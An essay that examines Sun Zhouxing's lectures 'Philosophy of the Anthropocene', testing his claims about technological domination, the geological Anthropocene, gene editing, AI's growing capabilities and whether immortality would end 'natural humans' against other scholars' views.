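# Sun Zhouxing's "Philosophy of the Anthropocene" on technology, artificial intelligence and the future of humans

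## The book, its author and the idea of the Anthropocene

*Philosophy of the Anthropocene* (《人类世的哲学》) is a collection of lectures by Sun Zhouxing, a Chinese philosopher whose editions of Heidegger and Nietzsche are standard in Chinese. The Commercial Press published it in November 2020. Sun argues that technology, rather than politics, religion or philosophy, now governs human life, a condition he calls technological domination (技术统治). He also holds that artificial intelligence and biotechnology may bring an end to "natural humans" (自然人类), his term for people whose bodies and minds technology has not remade. The Anthropocene (人类世) of the title is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity is the main force changing the earth. Geologists voted in 2024 not to adopt it.

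### From talks to a book

Sun lectured widely in the years before 2020, too much by his own account. In *技术与未来是一道哲学难题* ("Technology and the Future Are a Philosophical Puzzle"), a notice of the book in the magazine Xinmin Weekly, the journalist Jiang Haofeng (姜浩峰) quotes him joking that he seemed to have caught an illness that made him talk everywhere. Sun chose and revised about 200,000 characters from these talks, a job he had long put off. He remarked that a person has only so much to say in one life and that he was tired of reading himself. He finished the revision only when he was bored at home during the pandemic.

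Sun was then a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai. By September 2022, Zhejiang University in Hangzhou listed him in its School of Philosophy, working on German philosophy and the philosophy of art and technology. When he spoke at a Fudan University conference in the summer of 2026, he was director of Zhejiang University's library and head of an institute for future philosophy, according to *AI时代认知外包，孙周兴：预感感知未来时，如何教和学？* (2026), a short report of the talk by the Shanghai news site 上观新闻.

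Sun's standing rests on his Chinese editions of Heidegger, in 30 volumes, and Nietzsche, in 14, both of which he oversees as chief editor. According to Su Manyi (苏蔓薏) (2026), in *来自哲学与艺术的思考*, a profile and interview for the business news outlet Yicai, nobody who studies either philosopher in Chinese can avoid the "Sun translations". He translates Heidegger's term *Ereignis* (often "event" or "appropriation" in English) as 本有, which is also the name of an art space that he and the chairman of a Shanghai biotechnology incubator started inside the incubator in 2018. In *Interpreting Heidegger in China*, Wang and Wang (2026) divide mainland Chinese work on Heidegger into two main approaches and name Sun as the champion of the "contemporary" one, which starts from modern concerns, above all nihilism and the dominance of technology.

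### Future philosophy

Sun calls his programme future philosophy (未来哲学). Its premise, according to Su, is that traditional metaphysics has ended and philosophers must rebuild their subject to take account of technology, digital life and the Anthropocene. So Sun starts from conditions he thinks are coming and works back to the concepts people will need for them.

An early example is *马克思的技术批判与未来社会* ("Karl Marx's Critique of Technology and the Future Society") (Sun, 2019), an article from Sun's Tongji years. He treats Marx as a pioneer in the philosophy of technology and ties the critique of alienated labour, work over which the worker has lost control, to a critique of technology. In his view, artificial intelligence and biotechnology are speeding up the technicisation (技术化) of body and mind, in which technology replaces or alters what was natural in them. He expects this to produce, before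 long, a new form of human being and a new civilisation, one that may come close to the society Marx hoped for.

Sun is much darker in 机器人全球资讯's *浙大教授孙周兴：人类被AI取代的未来，还远吗？* (2026), a reprinted interview in which he warns that the new technologies expose natural humans to a risk of annihilation. The interview probably dates from about 2024, since the interviewer treats OpenAI's video generator Sora as a novelty. Sun calls technology a double-edged sword and says that constant worry is useless and cheering is childish. The two forecasts can both be true if the people who live in the new civilisation are no longer natural humans. Judging whether that would be a fulfilment or a loss requires values as well as a forecast.

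By November 2026 Sun had extended the programme. He told Su that he was putting together a trilogy on future philosophy, planning a book on philosophical psychology, including counselling, and about to publish an article on ternary (three-valued) notation. Binary thinking allows only a yes or a no, he said, but people often have to answer "I don't know". As an engineering argument this is weak, because a binary machine can store "don't know" as one more code. His larger aim, as he explained it to Su, is for philosophers and artists to help rebuild the foundations of civilisation instead of leaving them to technical experts. Unlike a commentary on Heidegger, this programme depends on forecasts, because Sun's concepts for the new human being will have nothing to describe if that being fails to arrive.

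### An epoch or a period

Geologists divide the earth's past into eras (代), eras into periods (纪), and periods into epochs (世). The present falls in the Quaternary period of the Cenozoic era. The Quaternary began about 2.6 million years ago and has two epochs so far, the Pleistocene and the Holocene. The Holocene began 11,700 years ago, at the end of the last glaciation.

Jiang reports that Sun insists on this hierarchy because people who write about the subject often ignore it. Some speak of 人类世, a human epoch, some of 人类纪, a human period, and some mix the two. Those who want a human period would rename the whole Quaternary because humans appeared during it. Those who want a human epoch make a bolder claim about a much shorter time, that people have changed the earth so much that the Holocene is over. Sun is right that the terms are confused. Fang Xiuqi (方修琦) (2024), a geographer at Beijing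 Normal University, notes in *人类世的多角度透视*, a review of the concept, that scholars in the humanities also translate "Anthropocene" as 人类纪 and 人新世.

Sun traces the idea to the geologist Aleksei Pavlov in 1922. In Jiang's retelling, Pavlov proposed the Anthropocene because he thought the time since humans appeared should no longer count as Holocene. This fits badly with Sun's own distinction between a human period and a human epoch. Humans appeared long before the Holocene began, so a unit that starts with their appearance is closer to a period.

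The word entered formal science much later. Fang credits Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for explaining the ozone hole. At a meeting in Cuernavaca, Mexico, in February 2000, Crutzen grew impatient with colleagues who kept referring to the Holocene and interrupted to say that the earth was already in the Anthropocene. He first dated the change to the late eighteenth century, when carbon dioxide and methane began to rise in the air preserved in ice cores. His test was what people had done to the planet, and the evidence Sun lists is based on the same test.

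### The six signs

Jiang reports six things that Sun counts as proof of the new epoch. Fang's review supplies figures for each.

| Sign | Sun's comment, from Jiang | Scale of the change, from Fang |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive elements in the strata | Come from bombs, power stations and especially leaking waste; Pavlov could not have seen them | Thermonuclear tests since 1952 have marked sediments worldwide, and some traces will last at least 100,000 years |
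| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | People could already sense it in Pavlov's time; it has grown worse since | More than two-thirds of the human-caused increase dates from after 1950 |
| Concrete, plastic and aluminium | Already present in Pavlov's time | Plastic output rose from about 1 million tonnes in 1950 to 500 million a year; over half of all cement dates from the past two decades |
| Reshaping of the land | Without precedent in scale, following industrialisation | Farms, cities and other development have directly altered nearly half of the land surface |
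| Nitrogen | Comes from fertiliser and similar sources | Nitrogen compounds, mainly fertiliser, rose from under 4 million tonnes in 1950 to 85 million in 2015 |
| Greenhouse effect | A sign in its own right | Warming is pushing the climate off the glacial cycle of the past 2.6 million years |

The figures support Sun's claim about the size of the change, but they offer less support for the connection he draws between Pavlov and the present. Though concrete and plastic existed in 1922, nearly all the growth came after 1950, so Pavlov could hardly have inferred a new epoch from the quantities of his day.

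The list is also loose as a geological case. Carbon dioxide and the greenhouse effect are a cause and its consequence, so Sun comes close to counting one change twice. To draw a boundary, a geologist needs a trace that appears in sediments around the world at nearly the same time. Plutonium from bomb tests meets that standard best, but Sun stresses leaking nuclear waste, which is mostly a regional problem. Fang's list of changes since the mid-twentieth century also includes the disruption of the water cycle and a mass extinction of species. Sun's six signs leave out both, and the second omission is odd for a philosopher whose main worry is the end of a natural form of life.

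### The vote of 2024

To define a new epoch, geologists need a start date and a "golden spike", a reference point in one deposit where they can see the old unit give way to the new. The Anthropocene Working Group, which the geologists' subcommission for the Quaternary set up in 2009, spent more than a decade on both. Crutzen had proposed the industrial revolution as the start, other scientists proposed early farming some 8,000 years ago, and one pair proposed 1610, when carbon dioxide was at its lowest in the Holocene. The group settled on the mid-twentieth century, the start of what earth scientists call the Great Acceleration, when population, energy use and industrial output began to climb steeply.

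The Anthropocene Working Group then compared twelve sites. In July 2023 it chose Crawford Lake, near Toronto, where a layer of sediment settles each year and stays undisturbed, so researchers can date the layers by counting them, like tree rings. The amount of plutonium in them rises in the early 1950s. Sihailongwan, a lake in northeast China with a similar record, was the other finalist.

In March 2024 the Quaternary subcommission voted the proposal down, and the International Union of Geological Sciences confirmed the result. Fang writes that under the rules nobody can reopen the matter for at least ten years. He explains that the geologists still disagreed about the start date, the reference site, and whether the Anthropocene is an epoch or a geological "event", a looser category. He adds that they did not deny that people have transformed the earth.

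Sun published before the vote, and his argument did not depend on it. In Jiang's account, he holds that "technology and the future" has become an urgent question whether the present belongs to the Holocene or to the Anthropocene. This defence is sound as far as it goes, because he needs the tonnages and the plutonium to show that human industry now works on the scale of the planet, and these are the same under either name.

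The vote weakens Sun's case somewhat, because a ratified boundary would have supported the idea of a sharp break between one age and the next. Some of the geologists who objected see a long, uneven process instead. But ratification could never have supported the more disputed half of his thesis. A layer of mud in a Canadian lake can show what people have done to the earth, but not whether technology is remaking the human body and mind or whether people still have control over it.

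On that last point, the term "Anthropocene" is at odds with Sun's argument, because it implies that humans play the leading part. Fang describes critics who find this unfair to most of humanity and prefer "Capitalocene", which blames capital; Crutzen himself attributed the change mainly to a quarter of the world's population. Sun has a different difficulty with the question of who is responsible. In the interview that 机器人全球资讯 reprinted, he says technology now looks like an autonomous system, and when he asks who is driving it (Elon Musk? Bill Gates?), he answers "yes and no". If nobody is in control, it is strange to name the age after humans. For this part of his case Sun relies on philosophy, mostly on the two authors he has spent his career editing.

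### What Sun takes from Heidegger and Nietzsche

Sun takes from Heidegger the idea that technology is more than a collection of tools. In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), Heidegger argued that modern technology is a way in which the world appears to people. A river appears as a supply of electric power, a forest as a supply of timber, and eventually people themselves as a resource. No one chose this outlook, and it comes before any decision about a particular machine, so using machines more wisely does not remove it. Sun follows Heidegger when he calls technology humanity's settled fate, which no power can now resist, and when he recommends an attitude he names in English, "let be", which recalls Heidegger's *Gelassenheit*, or releasement. Heidegger also held that the spread of technology over the planet had brought philosophy to an end. In *For a Planetary Thinking*, Yuk Hui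 (2020) takes this claim as the starting point for his own work, and Sun's future philosophy begins from a similar ending. No measurement could refute Heidegger's claim about technology, because it concerns how things appear to people, but Sun often draws from it predictions about jobs, bodies and survival that can turn out wrong.

Sun draws on Nietzsche to explain what is at stake. For Nietzsche, nihilism is the condition in which the highest values lose their hold. Sun thinks technology is hastening it, and he told the same interviewer that new technologies have already weakened the system of values that natural humans built up over 2,500 years. He borrows Nietzsche's word "decadence" for the decline of humans' natural powers. An essay in the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2020) explains that Nietzsche's Zarathustra sees two paths after the death of God. One leads to the overman, who overcomes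 what humans have been so far and creates new values, and the other to the last man, who wants only comfort. When Zarathustra fails to win the crowd over to the overman, he describes the last man in the hope of disgusting them. The distinction helps in reading Sun because "the end of natural humans" could mean either outcome. Technology might give people longer lives and better memories and still leave them last men, since the overman must create values and no one has shown that an improved body or brain would do that for him.

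## How technology comes to rule nature and the human body

Sun's claim that natural humans may come to an end depends on three terms. One is *technological domination* (技术统治), by which he means that technology itself rules. A country full of machines would not meet this definition if its politicians or priests still decided what the machines were for. Chinese writers sometimes use the same phrase to translate "technocracy", but that is rule by technical experts, whom someone could in principle dismiss.

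*Technicisation* brings people under this rule. In the abstract of his article on Marx, Sun (2019) explains the word as "non-naturalisation" (非自然化) and calls the process double because it changes body and mind together. *Natural humans* are defined only negatively, as people whom technicisation has not yet remade, which leaves open how much technology a person can take in before they stop being natural.

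### The argument

Sun made his case over several years and in several places. Put in order, it has five steps.

1. Technology has changed the earth on the scale of a natural force. The book starts here, in Jiang's account.
2. The same power is turning on human beings. Jiang reports that Sun raises this as a question, whether people themselves will become "virtual".
3. AI and biotechnology are remaking the human mind and body. Sun argues this in the article on Marx.
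4. No other force can resist technology. Sun said so in the interview that 机器人全球资讯 reprinted.
5. Technology is therefore humanity's settled fate, a conclusion Sun draws in the same interview.

The article appeared in Academic Monthly (学术月刊) in June 2019, more than a year before the book. Its theme, "modern technology and future civilisation", is close to that of the book, which Wang and Wang describe as twelve lectures on "Technology and the Future". It is unclear whether Sun turned the article into one of the lectures.

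The interview is part of a series by the dairy brand Telunsu, the media company Yitiao and Fudan University's School of Philosophy. The interview almost certainly dates from 2024, because its introduction mentions a McKinsey report from "last year" with figures close to those McKinsey published in June 2023.

Sun's argument depends mostly on the claim that no force can resist technology. Even if technology has changed the earth and is now changing people, the outcome would still be open if governments or citizens could stop it.

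### From the earth to the human being

Scientists broadly support the starting point. In *人类世科学*, a programme for a science of the Anthropocene, Liu Congqiang and colleagues (2025) begin from Crutzen's view that human activity has overtaken natural forces in driving the earth system. But people began to change the earth long before modern technology, and in *The deep Anthropocene*, Stephens, Ellis and Fuller argue from archaeology that human influence was already extraordinary in the distant past. Early farmers cleared forests while living under gods and kings, so a changed earth does not prove that technology rules the people who changed it.

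Sun moves from the earth to human beings with an example from the sociologist Georg Simmel's theory of money. As Jiang retells it, metal coins were a virtual form of goods, paper notes a virtual form of coins, and online payment a virtual form of notes. By the end, every value was expressed as a sum of money. Sun then asks whether the same will happen to human beings. The example helps explain how measurement spreads, but not how people themselves might change, since paying by phone instead of in silver doesn't change a sack of rice. To explain such a change in people, Sun needs the two technologies he names in the article on Marx.

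Schütze and Latzer (2026), in *The Transhumanist Anthropocene*, describe the same turn in more detail. In their account, the force that people once directed mainly at the environment is now also aimed at human biology and thought. They attribute this to transhumanism, whose followers believe that people can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Some transhumanists want healthier, more capable and longer-lived humans. Others hope to leave biology behind by merging with machines or uploading their minds.

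Sun sees the cause as something close to an autonomous system, but Schütze and Latzer see it as a programme with identifiable backers, including technology billionaires and Silicon Valley venture capital. They also connect the programme to existing damage to the planet, since building AI takes energy and mined metals and leaves toxic waste. Their evidence, however, is mostly about what transhumanists want. Heavy investment in a plan to redesign human evolution doesn't show that the plan will succeed, and Sun's forecast requires it to succeed.

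Sun draws his own evidence that the mind is already changing from everyday life. In the interview, he describes AI as a system of computation and algorithms that people have already entered, above all through their phones, and warns against picturing it as a humanoid robot. He says the phone has become an important part of the body, takes up perhaps a third of daily life and is now a main way of learning. Brain-computer interfaces, he says, will force people to redefine teaching and learning if they succeed.

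Sun speaks of natural humans as people who still exist and are in danger, so he needs a threshold for being technicised somewhere between relying on a phone and having an implant or an altered gene. If relying on a phone were enough, natural humans would already have become rare without much notice, whereas nearly everyone alive would still be natural under the stricter test.

### Were humans ever natural?

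Humans have never lived without technology, and it has changed their bodies before. Many people can digest milk as adults because their ancestors kept cattle or other dairy animals, which favored those who carried the right gene. Schütze and Latzer accept that humans "always have" changed. They also cite Anna Puzio, a philosopher of technology, who argues that we cannot define what a human being is by drawing a clear line between the natural and the artificial.

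The best way to defend Sun's term is to base it on deliberate design. On this reading, natural humans may use tools, and the tools may even alter them over thousands of years, but nobody sets out to engineer the species. Herders, for example, did not keep cattle in order to change their own descendants' genes. Schütze and Latzer also draw the line here, because they consider the deliberate pursuit of a re-engineered human being new.

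This gives Sun a usable distinction, but it would exclude the smartphone, his most familiar example, from the kind of change that ends natural humans. People took up smartphones to talk, shop and pass the time, and hardly anyone meant to alter the species. Gene editing would still count as that kind of change.

### Gene editing

Sun told his interviewer that gene editing may bring very long life but may also contaminate and harm the human gene pool beyond control. He asked whether he was for or against it and did not answer. He mentioned this dilemma alongside much smaller ones, such as whether to replace a phone he had used for two or three years.

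The hope and the fear partly concern different procedures. Edits to an adult's blood or liver cells normally end with that patient, while edits to an embryo, egg or sperm cell can pass to later generations. Only heritable editing threatens the gene pool, and a few edited children among eight billion people would barely affect it. Sun's fear becomes realistic if heritable editing is common for generations, or if many parents choose the same edit before anyone discovers its harm. Sun's choice between "for" and "against" is too coarse, because one could reasonably support treatment for adults and oppose heritable editing.

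In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Shenzhen court sentenced him in December 2019 to three years in prison, and since March 2021 implanting an edited embryo has been a crime in China in serious cases. His decision to go ahead despite the rules fits Sun's pessimism, but the state then punished him and tightened the law, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no force can resist technology.

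Schütze and Latzer discuss the worry that enhancement will go to those who are already wealthy, so that a technological elite gains very long life and leaves everyone else behind. In that future, the remaining natural humans would be the people who could not pay. Sun discusses what will happen to natural humans in general and leaves out this division between rich and poor.

### Fate and choice

Sun's view of technology as fate is close to the truth for an individual. Someone who refuses a phone may have trouble paying for things, working or dealing with a school. The Berggruen Institute's *Is Technology a Smart Drug*, an account of an event about a book by four Chinese philosophers of technology, raises the possibility that people can no longer choose to give up technology's conveniences.

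Yet one of those four, Liu Yongmou, argues for a "choice theory" of controlling technology in an essay published in Arabic translation as *Technological Ethics* (2025). The two views are compatible, since a government can still decide what phone companies may do with a worker's data even if the worker cannot live without a phone.

The agricultural economist Luo Biliang gives an example from Hangzhou, where Sun works. In *利维坦：从农业到人工智能* (2025), Luo describes how the organisers of the Asian Games in 2023 combined the health codes, spending records and movements of three million spectators into digital profiles. The system could warn of crowding and send out coupons to draw people elsewhere. Luo concludes that such systems of control really come from each era's mechanisms of social selection rather than from its engineers.

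Talk of fate can also serve those who make such decisions. Schütze and Latzer call the story that AI is an unavoidable step towards the future "AI Futurism". This story helps technology firms because nobody has to justify something that is bound to happen. Sun has no commercial interest in telling it and worries about the result, but if he persuades people that resistance is impossible, they are less likely to resist.

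People now openly disagree about how fast AI should develop. In September 2026 the Chinese news site 观察者网 published a commentary, *"AI降速论"，没有回答一个根本性问题*, about a call to slow AI down by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The commentator criticises both those who want to speed up and those who want to slow down for treating technology as an end instead of a means. This argument makes sense only if somebody can change the speed, but it does not prove that anybody will.

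Sun could make a better case from competition. Each government or firm might carry on because it expects its rivals to, even if it could stop. The result would look like an autonomous system even though people made every decision in it. Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun describe something similar in *社会生产的自动化及其后果* (2026). They write that a technical structure independent of human intervention is about to emerge, but they see it as a stage in the automation that began with the industrial revolution. Such competition is hard to escape, but states have sometimes done so by agreement. Liu Congqiang and colleagues ask which "path dependences" and entrenched powers societies would have to break, and those terms fit the evidence better than "fate" does.

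Sun's own philosophy also gives reason to doubt that the future is fixed. According to Wang and Wang, he holds that the old experience of time as a line of progress has been dissolving since the middle of the nineteenth century, and he proposes "circular time" in its place. It would be odd for him to then treat technology as heading toward a single outcome. Li and Hu (2025), in *Heidegger on Freedom and Technology*, argue that even Heidegger, from whom Sun takes the idea of technology as destiny, was looking for a free relationship to it. In the interview that 机器人全球资讯 reprinted, Sun also says that everyone has a responsibility to speak up about technology and to join, as a citizen, in discussing its consequences, which would have little point if nobody could change them.

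Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology, objects to treating humanity as a single whole when discussing "humanity's fate". In an interview with CCCB Lab, he insists that there are many kinds of technological thinking, rooted in different views of the world. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui (2017) describes globalisation so far as largely one-sided, with technology and trade making one region's outlook the global standard. If he is right, technological domination has a history and a place of origin, and other societies might develop technology differently. His case would be stronger with an actual example of a society doing so, since China and its rivals are now building much the same kinds of AI.

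### Marx's society and the new human being

The hopeful side of Sun's forecast, a civilisation close to Marx's ideal, depends on what happens to alienated labour. In his 1844 manuscripts, Marx argued that workers who lose control of their work also become estranged from their own nature and from other people. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, he wrote that machines could cut necessary work to a minimum and leave people free to develop themselves. If AI takes over the labour, technicisation could bring Marx's ideal society nearer.

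But Marx did not expect machines to do this while a few people owned them. In *要警惕技术乌托邦主义* (2026), an attack on the belief that AI will bring abundance for all, the sociologist Sun Liping argues that nearly all the gains from AI are going to the owners of computing power and models. Even if they paid everyone a basic income, he expects the result to resemble the oil states of the Gulf, where the government gets its income from oil, so it hardly needs to tax its citizens and therefore hardly needs to answer to them. People whose work nobody needed would have even less bargaining power.

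The comparison has limits, since Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. But Norway had strong institutions before it had oil, which supports Sun Liping's main point that institutions decide who benefits. He is arguing against people who think technology leads automatically to paradise, and his argument applies just as well to the hopeful forecast in the article on Marx.

Marx's view of human nature raises a further problem for Sun. In 1844 Marx described communism as a completed naturalism, in which people recover their human nature, while Sun expects to approach communism through "non-naturalisation". Sun could reply that Marx also thought people make their own nature through labour and industry. That would remove much of the disagreement, but it would also mean that natural humans were already a product of technology and that their end would be one more change in a long series.

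### Has a new human being arrived?

Wei Meng and Ma Delin, philosophers in Xi'an, argue that no such break has taken place and reject the claim that a "post-human era" has already begun. Their article, *技术现象学视域下赛博格生存的考察* (2026), is about the cyborg, a human being with a technologically enhanced body or mind. They concede a good deal to people who think as Sun does: search engines and online platforms have changed how people learn, smartphones have become nearly inseparable from their owners, and generative AI now helps write texts.

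Wei and Ma say this would require the basic form of daily life to change, and that new technologies still depend on older ones. They point to the Rabbit R1, a 2024 AI device that was meant to open a new way of using computers but in practice did little more than a phone's voice assistant. In Beijing and Wuhan, driverless taxis did not replace ordinary taxis, and they faced doubts about safety and privacy and boycotts by taxi drivers. Wei and Ma also argue on philosophical grounds that virtual space has not become a place where a person can actually live, and that AI systems are not subjects in the way humans are, because they act on people's instructions instead of deciding for themselves.

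Some of this is now dated, because Wei and Ma submitted the article in May 2025, before AI agents that work for hours on a single instruction were common. They also observe that simulations of dead relatives sound mechanical when a conversation calls for a white lie, but better models can fix this. The point about instructions holds up better, because even an agent that works all day is usually doing a task someone gave it.

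Wei and Ma do not name Sun in their text or their references. The claim they attack is closer to that of Wang Xingfu (2023) in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问*. Its title refers to the arrival of a post-human civilisation, and Wang thinks ChatGPT may change the underlying logic of human civilisation. Sun's article places the new human being in the near future, so someone can accept everything Wei and Ma say about the present and still expect this new human being to appear. Wei and Ma do have an answer to Sun's looser remarks. In the interview he said that university students no longer read books and concluded that a new era had begun, but reading habits are weak evidence for so large a conclusion.

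The political scientist Zheng Yongnian takes nearly the opposite view in *AI时代，我们正经历前所未有的人文危机* (2026). He argues that AI is redefining the human being more completely and less visibly than anything before it, because it is both a tool that changes people and an environment that shapes them. Wei and Ma look for a new device that displaces the phone, so their test would miss such a change if it reached people through the phones they already had.

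But a hidden change is also very hard to disprove. To make the forecast testable, Sun would have to name an ability or form of life that natural humans have and the new humans will lack, and give a more definite date than the "not-far future" he wrote of in 2019.

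## Artificial intelligence and the end of natural humans

Sun has suggested that death is one such difference. According to Jiang, Sun argues that if people become immortal with the help of AI, humanity will in effect already have died out. In Jiang's account, Sun's argument starts with the virtual forms of money, then turns to three worries he borrows from Henry Kissinger and then to the levels that AI may reach.

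### From virtual money to digital existence

Sun asks whether people will become "virtual" as money did when notes replaced coins and digital entries replaced notes. Banknotes were originally promises that holders could exchange for metal. Governments later withdrew that right, but people kept using the notes, so the substitute worked without the original. In the same sense, a virtual human would be a program that did everything a person does after the body was gone.

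Money could change in this way because anything people accept as payment is money, but it is much less clear that anything that behaves like a person is a person. Functionalists, who define a mind by what it does, think a computer could have a mind if it performed the same functions as a brain. Others think a mind requires a living body. Sun's example works only if the functionalists are right, and he offers no argument for their view.

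Simmel only partly supports Sun here. In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), he discussed wergild, the sum that a killer in early Germanic law paid to the victim's family. He argued that, while money became more abstract, people gradually came to believe that no sum could match the worth of a human life. But he also thought that a money economy gets people into the habit of calculating about everything, which is closer to Sun's concern.

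Sun calls life lived through data and devices digital existence (数字存在). In the interview reprinted by 机器人全球资讯, he says that the new human being will have a double existence, embodied and digital. He argues that the digital half has its own logic, sense of time and kind of truth, so people who judge it by the rules of everyday life can no longer tell what is real. When the interviewer brought up *The Truman Show*, a film whose hero discovers that his home town is a television set and walks out of it, Sun answered that natural humans probably cannot walk out of theirs.

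Sun's claim about truth is well founded, since a generated video can show an event that never happened. His claim about logic is doubtful, because a payment by phone follows the same arithmetic as a payment in coins. His figures are also doubtful. He told Su that people spent 0.01% of their time online in 1981 and over 60% in 2024. The 2024 figure would mean more than 14 hours a day for everyone on earth, though about a third of the world's population did not use the internet that year. He may have confused the share of time with the share of people.

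Most people already have a digital existence as Sun describes it, and they remain human in every ordinary sense. Digital existence threatens natural humans only if it replaces embodied existence or changes how people think.

### Kissinger's three worries

Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, feared a change of that kind. He listed three areas of concern in his 2018 essay for The Atlantic, *How the Enlightenment Ends*. Jiang's summary of what Sun took from them is accurate almost word for word.

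- AI may produce results that nobody intended. Kissinger thought this more likely to come from a misread instruction than from a revolt. His example was Tay, a chatbot that its makers designed for friendly conversation and that became racist.
- AI may achieve its goals but change human thinking and values along the way. People had played Go partly to learn lessons for the rest of life, he wrote, whereas the program AlphaGo played only to win, and so changed the game.
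- AI may reach its goals without being able to explain its conclusions. Kissinger asked what would become of human consciousness in a society that could no longer interpret its own world.

Sun, or Jiang in summarising him, turns Kissinger's closing request to his government into a task for philosophers. In Jiang's version, Kissinger warns that it will be "too late" unless philosophy and the humanities advance before AI reaches a certain level. Kissinger did complain that the age had produced a powerful technology "in search of a guiding philosophy". But his "too late" refers to a national effort, which he suggested a presidential commission could help start, and he did not set a level of AI as the deadline.

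Jiang's list omits the passage in the essay that comes closest to Sun's question about virtual humans. Kissinger's "most ominous concern" was that AI could diminish the human condition "as it turns it into data". He meant that people would lose abilities they had stopped using, not that they would move into computers. This could happen even if AI did not match humans in general.

### From weak AI to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

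The book divides AI by ability into weak AI, which handles limited tasks, strong AI, which matches humans in general ability, and super AI, which surpasses them. In 2020 Sun judged that the world had reached weak AI but was still far from strong AI. The philosopher John Searle had introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 to mean the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

Sun's placement was reasonable when he made it. The best-known language model of 2020, GPT-3, wrote fluent paragraphs but could reliably do little that would take a person more than a few seconds. The evaluation organisation METR measures this ability with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving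 rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

On 20 November 2026, the day METR published those results, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It no longer makes sense to call a system "weak" when it can help find such a proof, write software and translate Heidegger.

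"Strong" does not fit current AI well either. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sun's levels depend on ability rising along one line, with humans at a single point on it, but current AI is better than every human at some tasks and worse than a competent professional at others. The distance Sun saw in 2020 has shrunk a great deal in six years, though nobody can say exactly how much remains.

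The proof also clearly illustrates Kissinger's worry about explanation. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checking programs had accepted it.

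Mathematicians know that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true but cannot yet fully explain to one another why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page draft guide for human readers. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical terms but proves none of them outright.

This is milder than what Kissinger feared, because anyone can inspect all the reasoning and the problem is its length. A version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, followed within five days. Rubinstein wrote his guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems, so AI may also supply part of the explanation.

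### Would immortal humans be extinct?

Sun's claim about immortality sounds like a paradox because "the end of the human" can mean at least three things. The species may die out without successors, altered humans or machines may replace it, or people may live on but lose whatever made human life worth living, as Nietzsche's last men do. Immortality need not be an end in any of these senses.

Part of Sun's claim is true by definition. If natural humans are mortal, then a world that contained only immortal people would contain no natural humans. But it doesn't follow that anything terrible would have happened, just as it doesn't follow when a village has no children left because they have all grown up.

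Many people who want such a future agree with Sun about what would happen but see it as progress rather than an end. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and insisted that this was not oblivion. Yee, in *Immortality & A Galactic Future*, an essay for the magazine Philosophy Now, looks forward to humanity's "technological ascension". *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* (2023), an essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, explains that transhumanists take this view because they treat present human nature as a springboard or a halfway station.

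Jiang does not report how Sun thinks AI would make people immortal. AI could do so by repairing bodies or by copying minds, and the two methods have different implications.

Suppose doctors replace a woman's body over fifty years. They give her a new hip, then a new heart and kidneys, and finally tiny devices that take over from her brain cells one at a time. She keeps her memories, friends and temperament. At no point does anyone have reason to think she has died, and if everyone had the same treatment, humanity would not have died out. Sun could say that an altered successor had replaced her, but he would then have to say which operation did it. The hip replacement is surely too early. Replacing the brain matters more, since most cells in its outer layer last a lifetime, while the body renews many of its other cells.

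She has stopped ageing, but she is not immortal, because she can still drown or fall off a mountain. If her yearly risk of a fatal accident were 1 in 2,000, she would live for about 2,000 years on average.

The best philosophical support Sun could give his claim comes from Heidegger. He held that only humans really die, because only they know death as their own possibility and live in light of it, whereas animals merely perish. If he was right, beings without death would lack something essential to being human. But Heidegger's point depends on death being certain and possible at any moment, which is as true of this woman as of her grandmother.

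Sun's claim fits a copied mind much better. Suppose a machine scans a man's brain without harming him and runs the scan as a program. The program remembers his childhood and believes that it is him. But he is still sitting in the chair, and if he dies the next day, the program's survival seems a poor substitute for his own. If the scan destroys his brain instead, the program is the same, and the only difference is that the man is no longer there to deny that it is him.

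If everyone on earth used such a machine, the result could be a world of programs that were sure they had become immortal, with every human dead. Sun's claim would then be literally true. The deaths would also be hard to discover, because a program would report that it had survived whether it had or not.

Derek Parfit gave the best-known reply to this line of thought in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that the continuity of memory and character is what people should care about in survival, and that a good copy preserves it. On his view, the biological species would end, but its members would lose little that mattered.

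Moravec made the case even harder by imagining a robot surgeon who replaces a brain with a simulation bit by bit while the patient stays awake. The patient becomes a program, like the man in the chair, but the change is gradual, as it was for the woman. Anyone who thinks the woman survives and the man does not must explain why survival should depend on how fast the surgeon works.

Sun has since found a reason to doubt that a full copy is possible. 上观新闻 reported in 2026 that he thinks living bodies contain "Gödel information" that digital computation cannot reach. If he is right, the programs would lack something, which would strengthen his claim about extinction for the copied mind, but not for the woman unless her new parts were digital too.

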